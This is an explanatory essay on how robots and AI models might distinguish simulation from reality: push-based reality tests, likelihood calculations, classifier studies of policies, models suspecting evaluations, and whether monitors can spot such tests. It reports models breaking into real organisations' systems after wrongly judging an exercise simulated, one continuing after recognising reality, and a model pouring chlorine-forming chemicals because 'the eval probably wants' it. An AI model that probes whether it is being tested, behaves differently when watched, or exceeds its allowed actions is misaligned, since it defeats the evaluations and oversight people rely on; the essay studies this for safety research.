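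For a metal block sliding down a slope, the best engine's error was 0.58 of that scatter, so the simulated slide was closer to the average than a typical real slide was. For a bouncing rubber ball, the best engine's error was 15.6 times the scatter. In simulations of Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, two engines passed on only a fifth to a quarter as much momentum as the real toy did, and the third produced no valid result. For soft foam, even the best errors were at least ten times the scatter.

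The error also depended heavily on the simulator. When a metal block slid on a turntable, Isaac Sim's error was 0.17 times the real scatter and Newton's was 20 times. A push that reveals nothing in one simulator may therefore reveal a lot in another.

Video generators, which some researchers now use as simulators, were far worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave six of them a first frame and a description of the scene. In the best attempt, a falling ball accelerated at 1.84 m/s² instead of 9.81, a difference that a robot tested inside such a video could notice with almost no need to touch anything.

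Sensor noise also differs, although published comparisons cover it much less. A simple simulated force sensor adds independent random errors of a fixed size to the true force. A real one may also drift as it warms up, or pick up vibration from the motors. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) say that some differences in friction, softness and sensing noise are unavoidable in tasks with a lot of contact, even after engineers have matched the simulator to the real setup, but they don't measure the difference in noise.

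### How much one push reveals

Suppose a robot slides a 1 kg box slowly across the floor. It expects a force of 3.92 N if the world is real and 3.82 N if the world is simulated, and its sensor readings scatter by 0.5 N. It reads 4.22 N. That reading is about 1.15 times as probable if the world is real as it is if the world is simulated, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. A robot that started at even odds would now put the probability that the world is real at about 53%.

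The likelihood ratios from independent pushes multiply, so it is convenient to take logarithms and add them. The natural logarithm of 1.15 is 0.14, and the unit is the nat. Readings vary, and some will favour the wrong world. The KL divergence is the average log likelihood ratio, in nats, that one observation gives in favour of the true hypothesis. For two bell-shaped predictions a distance *d* apart, with the same noise *s*, it is

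*d*² / (2*s*²).

With *d* = 0.1 N and *s* = 0.5 N, each push yields 0.02 nats of evidence on average. To move from even odds to 99%, the robot needs a combined ratio of 99 to 1, which is 4.6 nats. The average evidence reaches that level after about 230 pushes. If *d* were 0.5 N, each push would yield 0.5 nats on average and the robot would need about 9 pushes.

The robot may also be unlucky. After 230 pushes with the smaller difference, the total is typically about 3 nats above or below 4.6, and about one time in fifteen it favors the wrong world.

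Thousands of readings from a single push wouldn't easily solve this, because they would all share the same grip and patch of floor.

The formula can also be applied roughly to the results in *GAUGE*, using the scatter between real trials as the noise. The best simulated slide provides about 0.17 nats of evidence, so a robot would need to watch about 27 slides to reach 99% confidence. The best simulated bounce provides more than 100 nats, so a single bounce would settle the question for a robot that knew exactly what to expect in each world.

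Sensor noise can reveal a simulation even if the average forces match. Suppose the real sensor's readings scatter by 0.5 N and the simulated sensor's by 0.4 N. In the real world, each independent reading then gives about 0.06 nats of evidence, and about 80 readings are enough for 99% confidence. An arm could collect those while holding still, so the robot would get the evidence incidentally, and there may be no action to classify as a test.

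### When the robot doesn't know the simulator's settings

All these figures depend on the robot knowing what the simulator would predict, and it usually won't. A simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.39 gives the 3.82 N in the example, but one with a coefficient of 0.40 gives 3.92 N, the same as in the real world. If the robot doesn't know the simulator's setting, it can't learn which world it is in by repeating the same slow push. It can only work out from the readings what the friction coefficient would have to be.

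A difference counts as firm evidence only if no setting of the simulator can reproduce it. For a set of pushes, the firm evidence is

the smallest value, over all possible settings, of the sum of *d*² / (2*s*²).

For example, the robot can test for the pyramid shortcut by pushing the 1 kg box once along the pyramid's axis and once diagonally. On a uniform real floor with a coefficient of 0.40, both pushes take 3.92 N. A simulator that uses the shortcut with the same coefficient would predict 3.92 N along the axis and 5.55 N on the diagonal. The pair of pushes would yield about 5.3 nats.

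But a simulator with a coefficient of 0.32 would come closer. It predicts about 3.2 N along the axis, which is too low, and 4.5 N on the diagonal, which is too high. No other coefficient fits better overall, and about 1.8 nats of evidence remain. Not knowing the friction removes two-thirds of the evidence, so the robot needs about three pairs of pushes instead of one. If it had pushed only along the axis, it would have no evidence.

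Researchers have seen friction settings absorb other errors in practice. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) searched for the settings that made three simulators best match 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The measured friction coefficient was 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each simulator may need a different value to make up for effects its contact model leaves out.

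With those settings, the simulated cubes followed the real ones fairly well. The average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. But the simulators generally failed to reproduce the bounce. Hand-tuning could remove MuJoCo's excess bounce on a particular toss, but no change of settings reduced its average error across all tosses. A robot might therefore find a setting that explains one toss, but after many tosses it could find that no setting explains them all.

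The bounce is therefore a better candidate for firm evidence than the slide. But the error in *GAUGE* exaggerates what a cautious robot could claim, because the researchers left most of the engines' settings at their defaults, and tuning them might well have brought the simulated ball closer to the real one. Acosta and colleagues tuned their simulators and still had trouble with bounces, but they used the 2021 versions.

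Counting only results that no simulator setting can reproduce may be too strict. Engineers tend to leave settings at round numbers, so a friction coefficient of exactly 0.5 on every surface in the room would be suspicious, even though a real room could have it. A robot with reasonable beliefs about engineers' habits could weight each setting by how likely they are to choose it. An unusual coefficient would stand out less to a policy trained with domain randomisation, because it has met simulated floors with many different coefficients.

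The two hypotheses are also less alike than the formula suggests. "Simulated" covers every simulator anyone might have built, including better ones than the robot has heard of. If the box slides equally easily in every direction, the robot can rule out a simulator with a pyramid-shaped friction limit, but not one with a round limit. Friction can also depend on direction in the real world, for example because of the pile of a carpet. A robot can therefore collect very strong evidence against a particular simulator and still be far from showing that its world is real.

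### Designing the push

Maximising Fisher information improves a robot's estimates of the parameters in one model, but choosing between models calls for a different experiment. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) notes that statisticians had given much less attention to designing experiments of this second kind.

George Box and William Hill worked on it in the 1960s. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes their method as Bayesian and sequential, with the KL divergence as its basis. After each experiment, the experimenter updates the probability of each model and then picks the experiment whose outcome should separate them best. For two models with known predictions and equal noise, the score to maximise is

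*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / *s*²,

where *p* is the current probability of one of the models. At even odds, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. At 99% it is about 0.01, so the same push scores only a twenty-fifth as much. Box and Hill also allowed for uncertainty about each model's settings, which makes its predictions less definite and lowers the score of a push that depends on them.

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a stricter criterion in 1975. As *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) explains, they assumed that one model was true and chose the experiment that the rival model would fit worst, even with its settings adjusted for the best possible fit. The experimenter therefore maximises the minimum misfit. For bell-shaped noise, this is the same minimum as in the pyramid example.

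That example shows how much the two kinds of design can differ. A robot measuring friction on a uniform real floor gains nothing by changing the direction of its push, because every direction takes the same force. To rule out a simulator with a friction pyramid, only the direction matters, and by Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion the robot should make about 59% of its pushes along the axis and 41% on the diagonal.

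*Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) shows that T-optimal designs depend on quantities the experimenter doesn't know yet and are sensitive to bad guesses about them. A robot with the wrong idea of how simulators fail could therefore learn nothing from a carefully designed push of a box.

A robot can also measure and discriminate with the same action. *KL-optimum designs* (2012) cites earlier work on experiments that serve both purposes. A robot could accept a slightly worse estimate of the friction to get some evidence about which world it is in. By the definition, its push would be a reality test if the prospect of that evidence had changed the push at all.

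### What calibration removes

Engineers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its settings until the simulated readings agree with real ones, as in the ASID experiments.

The evidence each push provides is proportional to the square of the mismatch. If calibration reduces the mismatch in a push from 0.5 N to 0.1 N, the robot needs 25 times as many pushes, about 230 instead of 9.

Calibration can also make the results of whole tasks very similar in simulation and reality. Wang, Ruan and colleagues built a simulated copy of a two-armed robot and its table, and compared six policies on seven tasks such as stacking blocks and standing up a fallen cup. The best policy succeeded in 65.7% of its real attempts and 64.9% of its simulated ones. If those were the exact success rates, a robot counting its successes would need more than 30,000 attempts to be 99% sure whether it was in the simulation or the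 real world.

But the similar scores overstate how alike the two worlds were. The researchers first retrained each policy on simulated data, because policies moved straight into the simulator could behave erratically. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that lightly retraining five policies in a simulator improved the correlation between their simulated and real rankings from 0.70 to about 0.88. The retraining didn't change the simulator's physics, so every artefact that a robot could have detected before was still there.

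Calibrating the simulator weakens a test most when the robot assumes it knows the simulator's settings. In the pyramid example, changing the friction coefficient from 0.40 to the best-fitting 0.32 would cut that robot's evidence from 5.3 to 1.8 nats. A robot that allows for every coefficient the engineers might have chosen would lose little, because it relied on only 1.8 nats from the start.

To remove the rest, engineers have to change the simulator's equations or code, which can be easy. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a fixed threshold in how PhysX 5.3.1 handles very small triangles, and a later version has a much lower threshold. In their benchmark's scripted demonstrations, the lower threshold cut the number of episodes with an artefact from 18 to 1 for the can-and-basket task and from 6 to 0 for stacking three bowls. A robot that relied on flying cans as its sign of a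 simulation would have stopped seeing them after a software update, and might have concluded that its world was now real.

Other differences will be harder to fix. Engineers have to calibrate for particular objects, and Acosta and colleagues found that the best settings for their tossed cube were much stiffer than those for a two-legged robot landing from a jump. Testers also have little reason to perfect contacts that don't affect the task, so if a robot only has to stack boxes, they may never check how a simulated box bounces.

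### Hard cases

Some industrial robots have a dry-run mode, in which the control program runs but some of its commands have no effect. Suppose a robot nudges its own wrist before starting a job and checks whether the joint moved. If its commands are just being blocked, the arm and the boxes around it are still real, and the robot is checking its equipment, which is closer to fault detection than to a reality test. In some setups, though, the commands go to a simulated copy of the arm. The same nudge is then a reality test if the robot made it to find out whether it was moving the real arm or the simulated one.

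The distinction between a simulation and a dry run may not matter much to a safety tester, because a robot that behaves well only when its actions have no consequences could exploit either just as easily. A monitor that looks only for reality tests in the strict sense would miss the check on the wrist.

During calibration, a technician programs the arm to push a reference weight at several speeds, picking those at which she expects the simulator to be least accurate. She chooses these pushes because their outcomes would differ between the simulator and the real world. But she already knows which world the arm is in and wants to measure the difference, and the robot didn't choose the pushes. They are therefore not the robot's reality tests, although a recording of the arm alone would not show this.

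The robot could still learn something from the technician's pushes. If it has access to the readings and the simulator's predictions, she has given it a very good comparison of the two worlds. It would again be noticing evidence in passing.

A policy trained with a curiosity reward is harder to classify. The reward is for reaching situations that the robot's own model predicts badly. Suppose such a robot learned its model in a simulator and now works on a real floor. Its predictions will be worst where the simulator was least accurate, so it may bounce things, squash foam and collect the same data that a reality test would produce. These actions don't meet the definition of a reality test, because the robot has no hypothesis about simulation and chooses each action because it can't predict the result.

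Asking what the robot would have done if the two worlds had matched isn't enough to settle this case. With no mismatch to surprise it, the curious robot would have left the foam alone, and so would a robot testing reality. We can also ask what the robot would do with something equally surprising that gives no evidence about simulation, such as a box with a loose weight rolling about inside. The curious robot would shake the box, but a robot that only wanted to know whether its world was real would have no reason to.

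The same reasoning applies to a policy with no explicit goals. If training rewarded a network for behaving differently in simulated and real worlds, it might learn to make a small early movement that distinguishes them. Even if the network didn't represent the idea of a simulation, it would make the movement because the outcome differs between the worlds, so the movement can reasonably be counted as a reality test.

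The definition does not require the robot to have bad intentions. A robot might check whether its world is real so that it can be more careful if people are nearby. For example, before swinging a heavy load at full speed, it might tap the table to confirm that it is still in the simulator where its operators told it to practise. That tap is a reality test, and most operators would probably welcome it.

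*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's language models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made that description false.

One of the models, Mythos 5, considered publishing a malicious software package and reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the environment was a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

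The likelihood ratios used for pushes also apply here, and Mythos 5 got them wrong. It treated the date as almost impossible in a real system, when every real system would have shown it. According to Anthropic, the model based its conclusion on details it came across during the attack. A sound test of whether the internet connection was real could have prevented the harm if the model had run it before publishing anything.

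However, recognising that a target is real doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison of the models.

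A robot could also avoid the question by treating every person and every box as real. It would then not need to test reality for safety's sake, and its behaviour in a simulator would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But it would refuse some of the dangerous manoeuvres that engineers build simulators to try out. An operator who wants those manoeuvres can truthfully tell the robot that it is in a simulation. But if a mistake like the one in Anthropic's exercises made that statement false, a robot that never checks could not find out.

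## Whether trained robots already distinguish simulation from reality

A robot with a camera may be able to tell whether its world is simulated without pushing anything. The light in a rendered room differs from the light in a real one, and a neural network can detect the difference from one frame, before the arm has moved. The robot in the earlier slow-push example needed about 230 pushes to be 99% sure, but a single image might be enough. A monitor looking for odd movements would find none, because the robot would not have to move to run the test.

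Whether trained robots already distinguish simulation from reality depends on what "distinguish" means. At the least, it could mean that simulated and real scenes produce different internal values in the network, so the information is present. It could also mean that the policy uses this information and would move differently if the information changed. The system might also believe that it is in a simulation, meaning that it represents this as a fact about its situation and can reason from it. Finally, it might act to find out, which would make the action a reality test. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a car's automatic headlights use information about darkness without the car having any beliefs, and a person can believe that a room is a film set without ever knocking on the wall to check.

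Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a property by training an activation classifier, a simple classifier that reads out the property from the network's internal values. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies such classifiers to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In its real-world tests, the scene and the robot's starting position stay fixed while the instruction names a different object, such as "milk" instead of "ketchup". One classifier reads out the object and another the scene. As the title suggests, a policy could encode "milk" and still reach for the ketchup.

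### Pushing a T across a table

The most detailed evidence on whether trained robots distinguish simulation from reality comes from a simple task. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position and angle. The arm held a cylindrical pusher at a fixed height. The policy received colour images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, along with the pusher's position, but no force readings.

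Wei and colleagues trained each policy to imitate a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. A person steered the arm to produce 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 more in a simulator. The researchers used diffusion policies, which start from random movements and refine them step by step until they resemble the movements demonstrated for that situation.

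Adding simulated data helped a great deal when real data was scarce. With 10 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the best mixture of real and simulated data raised that to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, successes rose from 10 to 19. With 150, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts using real data alone. The experiments covered over 40 real-world policies and more than 800 trials, and the project page, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining for Diffusion Policies*, lists later totals of over 50 policies and 1,000 trials.

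Training rewarded these policies only for copying the right movement, not for distinguishing simulation from reality. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of four of them to predict whether a given moment came from the simulator or the real table. They did this for both the observation embedding, which is the network's compressed description of what the cameras show, and the final activations, which are the last internal values before the policy outputs a movement.

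| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Real share of training examples | Accuracy from observation embedding | Accuracy from final activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the simulated table had white light, slightly wrong colours and a slightly misplaced camera, while the real one had daylight and shadows. The scores from the final activations are more interesting. Later layers can keep or lose the information in the observation embedding but cannot add to it, and these policies kept much of it up to the choice of a movement. Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned that this information matters for that choice.

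A classifier might also achieve those scores partly by picking up the planner's style of movement. The planner's demonstrations were close to optimal and the human's were not, so the movements to be copied differed in style as well as in setting. The final activations have to determine the movement, so they would reflect that difference in style too.

Wei and colleagues also ran one policy on the real arm and found the three training examples closest to each short sequence of movements. Most of these examples were real, although the policy had learned from ten times as many simulated demonstrations. When the policy ran in the simulator, most were simulated. This result comes partly from the measure of closeness, which included the observation embedding, and that embedding already separated real scenes from simulated ones perfectly.

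### When the two worlds look the same

Researchers can test whether a policy needs some information by removing that information and seeing what gets worse. This is hard with a real table because simulated pictures never match it exactly. Wei and colleagues therefore built a second simulator to stand in for reality, with warm light, shadows and fuller physics, and a person provided the demonstrations. The original simulator kept its white light, planner and simplified physics, in which the block has no momentum and stops as soon as the pusher does.

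The researchers first made the two simulators look identical but left their physics different, and the policy's success rate fell slightly. Performance recovered when they gave the policy an explicit label identifying the simulator it was in. When the physics was identical, removing the visual difference raised the success rate.

Their explanation is that different physics calls for different movements. A block with momentum can slide a little after the pusher stops, while a block without momentum stops with it. If the two situations look the same, the policy is trained to make different movements for the same image and has no good way to tell which is right. When the physics is identical, the same movements work in both situations, and a visual difference only makes it harder to learn from both.

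A slight fall in success would be weak evidence by itself, because each policy had up to 200 trials and chance typically moves a success rate near 80% by about three percentage points. The recovery with a label and the reversal with matched physics make the explanation much more convincing.

These results support the claim about use, at least for pushing a block in simulation. However, they compare policies trained separately under each condition. A stricter test would take one trained policy and change only its information. Wei and colleagues came close to this by adjusting how strongly the label influenced a trained policy's movements. Using the label normally improved on ordinary training with mixed data, but exaggerating its effect did not. The policy had apparently already learned roughly how differently to act in the two worlds.

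In the condition with matching pictures, the policy still received a short history of images and pusher positions, so in principle it could have worked out the physics from how the block moved. If it had done this well, it would not have needed the label. These policies seem to have relied on appearance for information they could have got from motion.

### Harder tasks and a limit on separation

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to nut assembly, hanging up a mug and clearing a mug away. A program made about 3,000 simulated demonstrations for each task by adapting 50 human ones, so the real and simulated movements probably differed less in style than in the pushing experiments.

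Their analysis explains how a policy that merely copies demonstrations can come to separate the two sources. Let *w* be the share of training devoted to real data. Let *R* and *S* measure how typical the present observation, together with the movement under consideration, is of the real and the simulated demonstrations. A perfectly trained diffusion policy would give the real demonstrations a weight of

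*wR* / (*wR* + (1 − *w*)*S*)

and the simulated ones the rest. This is Bayes' rule, the same rule that turns a likelihood ratio into a probability. If a tenth of the training is on real data and the present moment is nine times as typical of the real demonstrations, they get a weight of 50%. If it is 99 times as typical, they get 92%.

That weight reflects only which of two sets of demonstrations the current situation resembles, although it looks rather like a belief about reality. If engineers moved the policy to a simulator whose pictures looked more like the real demonstrations, the weight on those demonstrations would rise. A policy can compute this weight without representing the idea that a world might be simulated.

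On the new tasks, a small two-layer network again separated the two sources with about 100% accuracy in every setting, including those where plots of the same internal values showed the sources overlapping. Performance on two of the three tasks, nut assembly and clearing away the mug, was again worse when the objects differed in mass, friction and size but looked similar than when they also looked different.

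Lei and colleagues suggest that the policies found it harder to tell simulation from reality when the objects looked similar, yet the classifier still separated the two almost perfectly. Both can be true if the information was present but the policies made poor use of it, so the classifier's scores should not count as evidence that the policies used it. The researchers also did not establish what the information was. It might be a shadow, the size of a mug, or a difference in how the arm's joints moved.

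Their main correction to the earlier work is that more separation can reduce success. When they added a training signal that pushed the internal values for the two sources further apart, success fell on all three tasks, from an average of 52% to 47%. A policy that keeps its sources entirely apart can't apply anything it learns in the simulator to the real world, while one that merges them completely can't adjust its movements to the world it is in. The best policies shared most of what they had learned across the two sources but kept them distinct enough to adapt.

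*Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* presents a method for learning task-relevant features that are the same in simulation and reality. Safety testers might hope that such a method would leave a policy unable to recognise a simulator. Lei and colleagues found that training a policy strongly enough to merge its features for simulated and real data did suppress the information that distinguishes the two. At that strength, though, policies whose features matched more closely tended to do worse at the task.

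Lei and colleagues compared several methods on real robots over 30 trials per task, with three mixtures of real and simulated data. Using each method's best mixture for each task, ordinary training on mixed data succeeded in 46 of 90 trials, and two methods that merge the sources each succeeded in 43. Adding a source label to ordinary training left the total at 46, perhaps because the pictures already gave the policy the same information. Combining merging and labelling raised the total to 63, in a version that chose its movements by blending equally what it would do with the label and what it would do without it.

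### What vision-language models write about their situation

The policies in these experiments output only movements, so they cannot answer questions about whether they are in a simulation or the real world. A vision-language model, a large network that accepts images and text, can write about its situation. Engineers have begun to use such models to control robots. The model issues commands such as "pick" and "pour", and other software works out the joint movements.

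In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six of these models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task pairs a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, an operator asks the robot to mix a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. In another, the robot has to light a candle directly under a curtain. The models faced each task in six settings. In four, the model gave a single answer, either in words or as a written plan. In the other two, it gave one command at a time and received the result, as a text log in one setting and as camera images from a simulated arm in the other. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of episodes when asked what an imaginary robot should do and in 47% when they controlled the simulated arm.

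A second model read whatever reasoning the tested models returned and flagged any sign that they suspected a test. On the hazardous tasks, it found such signs in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of command-loop episodes. Alt also reports that the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the images were not photorealistic.

Suspecting a test is different from believing that the world is simulated, because a test can take place on a real robot arm and a simulation can be a practice session or a game. When Alt had the reasoning checked again with revised instructions, a remark that the surroundings were simulated counted as suspicion of a test only if the model also suspected that someone was evaluating it.

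Suspicion was very uneven, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounting for 255 of the 397 suspicious episodes. When asked about an imaginary robot, it suspected a test in 61% of the hazardous episodes and 80% of the harmless control episodes, so the danger itself is very unlikely to have prompted the suspicion. In the command loop, it suspected a test in 9% of episodes with the text log and 29% with the simulated arm. Artificial-looking images might explain the increase, but the amount of reasoning and the form of the input also changed.

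Alt had made the tests harder to spot. Early versions presented the danger at once, and models often suspected a test, so the final version opens with one or two routine jobs from the same shift. A model in the simulator carries these out itself before it reaches the dangerous job. The 6% figure could therefore be higher on a benchmark that did less to avoid suspicion.

Every episode was a test and none involved a real arm, so a model that always suspected a test would have been right every time. The study can therefore show that some models suspect tests, but not how well they distinguish tests from real work.

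### Did suspicion change what the models did?

Each of the three open-weight models took the dangerous action less often in episodes where it suspected a test than in other episodes. Alt warns that if this holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often deployed robots act dangerously.

But the comparison pools all six settings, and most of the suspicion came in settings where the models were safer anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test most often when answering questions about an imaginary robot, where it almost never chose the dangerous action. It suspected a test less often when controlling the simulated arm, where it took the dangerous action 80% of the time. Dangerous actions would therefore be less common in episodes where the models suspected a test, even if suspicion had no effect.

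Alt's published counts are detailed enough to calculate the size of that gap. If suspicion made no difference, the expected number of dangerous actions in suspicious episodes would be the number of those episodes in each setting times the model's overall rate of dangerous actions in that setting, summed across settings. The same calculation gives the expected number for the remaining episodes, for comparison.

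| Model | Dangerous action, test suspected | Dangerous action, no suspicion | Expected from settings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 28% and 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 29% and 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 56% and 63% |

The mix of settings accounts for more than half of the gap for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, and all of it for Qwen3.8-27B. The remainder is about nine fewer dangerous actions than expected in DeepSeek's 255 suspicious episodes, and about four fewer in Kimi's 85. Suspicion may have made these two models slightly more careful. The remainder could also come from differences among the eleven tasks, which varied in how dangerous they proved and perhaps in how much they look like tests.

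In at least one episode, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had recognised that mixing the two bottles would release chlorine gas. It reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, but it went ahead and poured because "the eval probably wants the pour done".

The evidence is much weaker for the three closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries of its reasoning, and none of its 603 hazardous episodes with a summary showed suspicion. GPT-6.1 Sol returned reasoning in 104 of 640 hazardous episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 75, and one episode across the two models showed suspicion. These figures do not establish that the closed models were less suspicious, because a summary can omit a passing thought and missing reasoning gives no evidence either way.

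The labels look fairly dependable. Alt had the original labelling model and a different model each label all the reasoning again, with instructions to count tentative suspicion too. Among the 2,326 episodes covered by all three passes, the counts of episodes with suspicion were 299, 353 and 365.

Some vision-language models controlling a simulated robot write that they suspect a test, and occasionally write that they are in a simulation. This is the best available evidence of belief, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. The pushing and mug policies provide no such evidence, because their behaviour requires only that they sort scenes into two familiar kinds.

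### Whether any of them acted to find out

None of these studies measured whether a robot acted in order to learn if it was in simulation or reality. Wei et al. and Lei et al. tested what the policies encoded and how well they performed. Alt tested how the models responded to a danger and what they wrote.

Imitation does little to teach a policy such an action. The person who steered the real arm knew which table it was at, and the planner did not need that information, so the demonstrations contain no push meant to find out. Training scored each policy on how closely its movements matched the demonstrations, so an informative push that matched none of them would have counted as an error.

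Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, could differ from imitation. If a policy has to work in two worlds that look alike but have different physics, training could reinforce an early push that reveals the physics, just as it could reinforce an odd first step in a walking robot. Lei and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a natural extension of their work, but they studied only imitation.

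Engineers could look for such a push by training a policy in two worlds of this kind and then giving it a label that identifies its current world. If the policy made an extra push without the label but not with it, the push probably served to identify the world. The engineers would still have to check whether the policy used that information for the task or for some other purpose.

The vision-language models had fewer ways to investigate. Their commands let them pick, place, pour, open, close, switch things on and off, look up a record, speak and wait. They could not choose how hard to push something, so they had no direct way to measure friction. A model could have tested its surroundings by picking something up and examining the next image, but that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

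One of the household tasks does involve a question about what is real. The operator asks for a mug that is only a photograph on a monitor, and a robot that tries to grasp it damages the screen. A careful robot would check that the mug is there before reaching for it. But this check would not tell the robot whether its world is simulated, because the mug and the monitor are both simulated even in the control version, where a solid mug stands in front of the monitor.

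Alt has released all 11,480 episodes, so other researchers could search them for commands that a model gave to check its surroundings. They would have to rely mostly on the three open models, whose reasoning is complete.

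## The argument that reality tests and task work cannot be told apart

Take away the written reasoning, and a monitor that reviews a robot's work sees only an arm picking things up, pushing them and putting them down. A sceptic could argue that such a monitor has no hope of finding a reality test. The argument has four premises:

1. Competent work needs exploratory actions, and nobody can fix their number in advance.
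2. Any action that is informative about reality can also be informative about mass, friction or pose.
3. A robot could test reality using only actions that its task would justify.
4. The monitor sees only movements and their outcomes.

Therefore no monitor can do better than chance at telling a robot that tests reality from one that only works.

There is something right in every premise, but together they support a much weaker conclusion.

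### Exploration has no fixed quota

Some of the best evidence that skilled work involves exploring comes from Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes. They call a physical action pragmatic if its main function is to bring someone closer to a physical goal, and epistemic if its main function is to improve that person's thinking by saving memory, saving steps or preventing mistakes. Tying a string around a finger and scouting for a campsite are epistemic actions, and so would be a push made purely to test reality.

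Each Tetris piece appears in a random orientation. An L-shaped piece has four, so a player who turned it only to place it would make 1.5 turns on average. Players made more turns than such calculations predict. Some began within a tenth of a second, when part of the piece was still off the screen. An early turn brings the hidden squares into view up to 0.3 seconds sooner, and players made more of these turns when the visible part left both the shape and its position ambiguous. Turning a piece on the screen can also be quicker than imagining the turn, since the keystroke takes as little as 0.1 seconds and Kirsh and Maglio estimated from pilot data that imagining it takes about a second.

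If people explore this much even in a game that punishes delay, a robot arm handling unfamiliar boxes will probably need to explore too. Its engineers cannot say beforehand how many nudges it will need, because a wet floor or an unusual delivery could double the number.

But a monitor only needs to know roughly how much exploration is normal, and the amount seems to depend closely enough on the effort and benefits involved for that. Tetris players ran a piece to the wall and back before about 1% of drops, apparently to check that it was in the right column. These drops started an average of 19 or 20 squares up, where the column is hard to judge, compared with 13 to 16 squares for ordinary drops. The patrol robot that nudged boxes made about six nudges per layout when it reused its measurements, so its engineers would have had good reason to question sixty.

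The sceptic can answer that the benefit of exploring depends on what is going on inside the explorer. Kirsh and Maglio compare the Tetris player with someone shopping around for a camera. An economist can calculate the value of visiting one more shop without knowing how the shopper thinks, but the value of turning a Tetris piece half a second after it appears depends on which computation the player is in the middle of. Similarly, when a neural network controls an arm, the value of an exploratory movement depends on what the network is computing at the time.

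A monitor also can't assume that a well-trained arm will explore less than a beginner, because studies disagree about how skill affects exploratory moves. *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh) reports that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, while *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) reports the opposite trend for this kind of action.

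Given the first premise, the monitor probably has to learn what is normal by watching many ordinary shifts, which the premise doesn't rule out.

### What else a revealing push can measure

How a box responds to a push depends on its mass, its friction and where the gripper touches it, as well as on whether the box is simulated. An engineer can therefore nearly always name a physical quantity that a particular push could have measured.

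The second premise is still false if taken literally. An arm that holds still in empty air may get evidence about reality from the noise in its force sensor, but that noise contains no information about any box.

Further readings also eventually become almost useless for a job while still helping a robot find out whether its world is real. Twenty-five readings from a plain lift give a box's mass to within about 10 g. Another 75 would cut the error to 5 g, but few packing jobs need that precision. If the robot knows what to expect in a real world and in a simulated one, the hundredth independent reading provides as much evidence, on average, about which world it is in as the first.

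Different questions also call for different movements. The best push for estimating a quantity is often not the best for choosing between two models. An experiment on people suggests that an onlooker can notice such differences. For *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent clips of the same volunteer and judged which clip showed which task. They were right 76.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

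In that first version, the box held coins in one round and a single solid object in the other, so observers might have been able to tell the rounds apart by the contents. The researchers then put the same 20 small cubes in the box for both rounds without telling the volunteers, and observers were still right 63.7% of the time. Volunteers often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape. In another version, with harder guessing games, observers succeeded even with volunteers who had got both answers wrong. The movements therefore reflected what people were trying to learn, not only what they found out.

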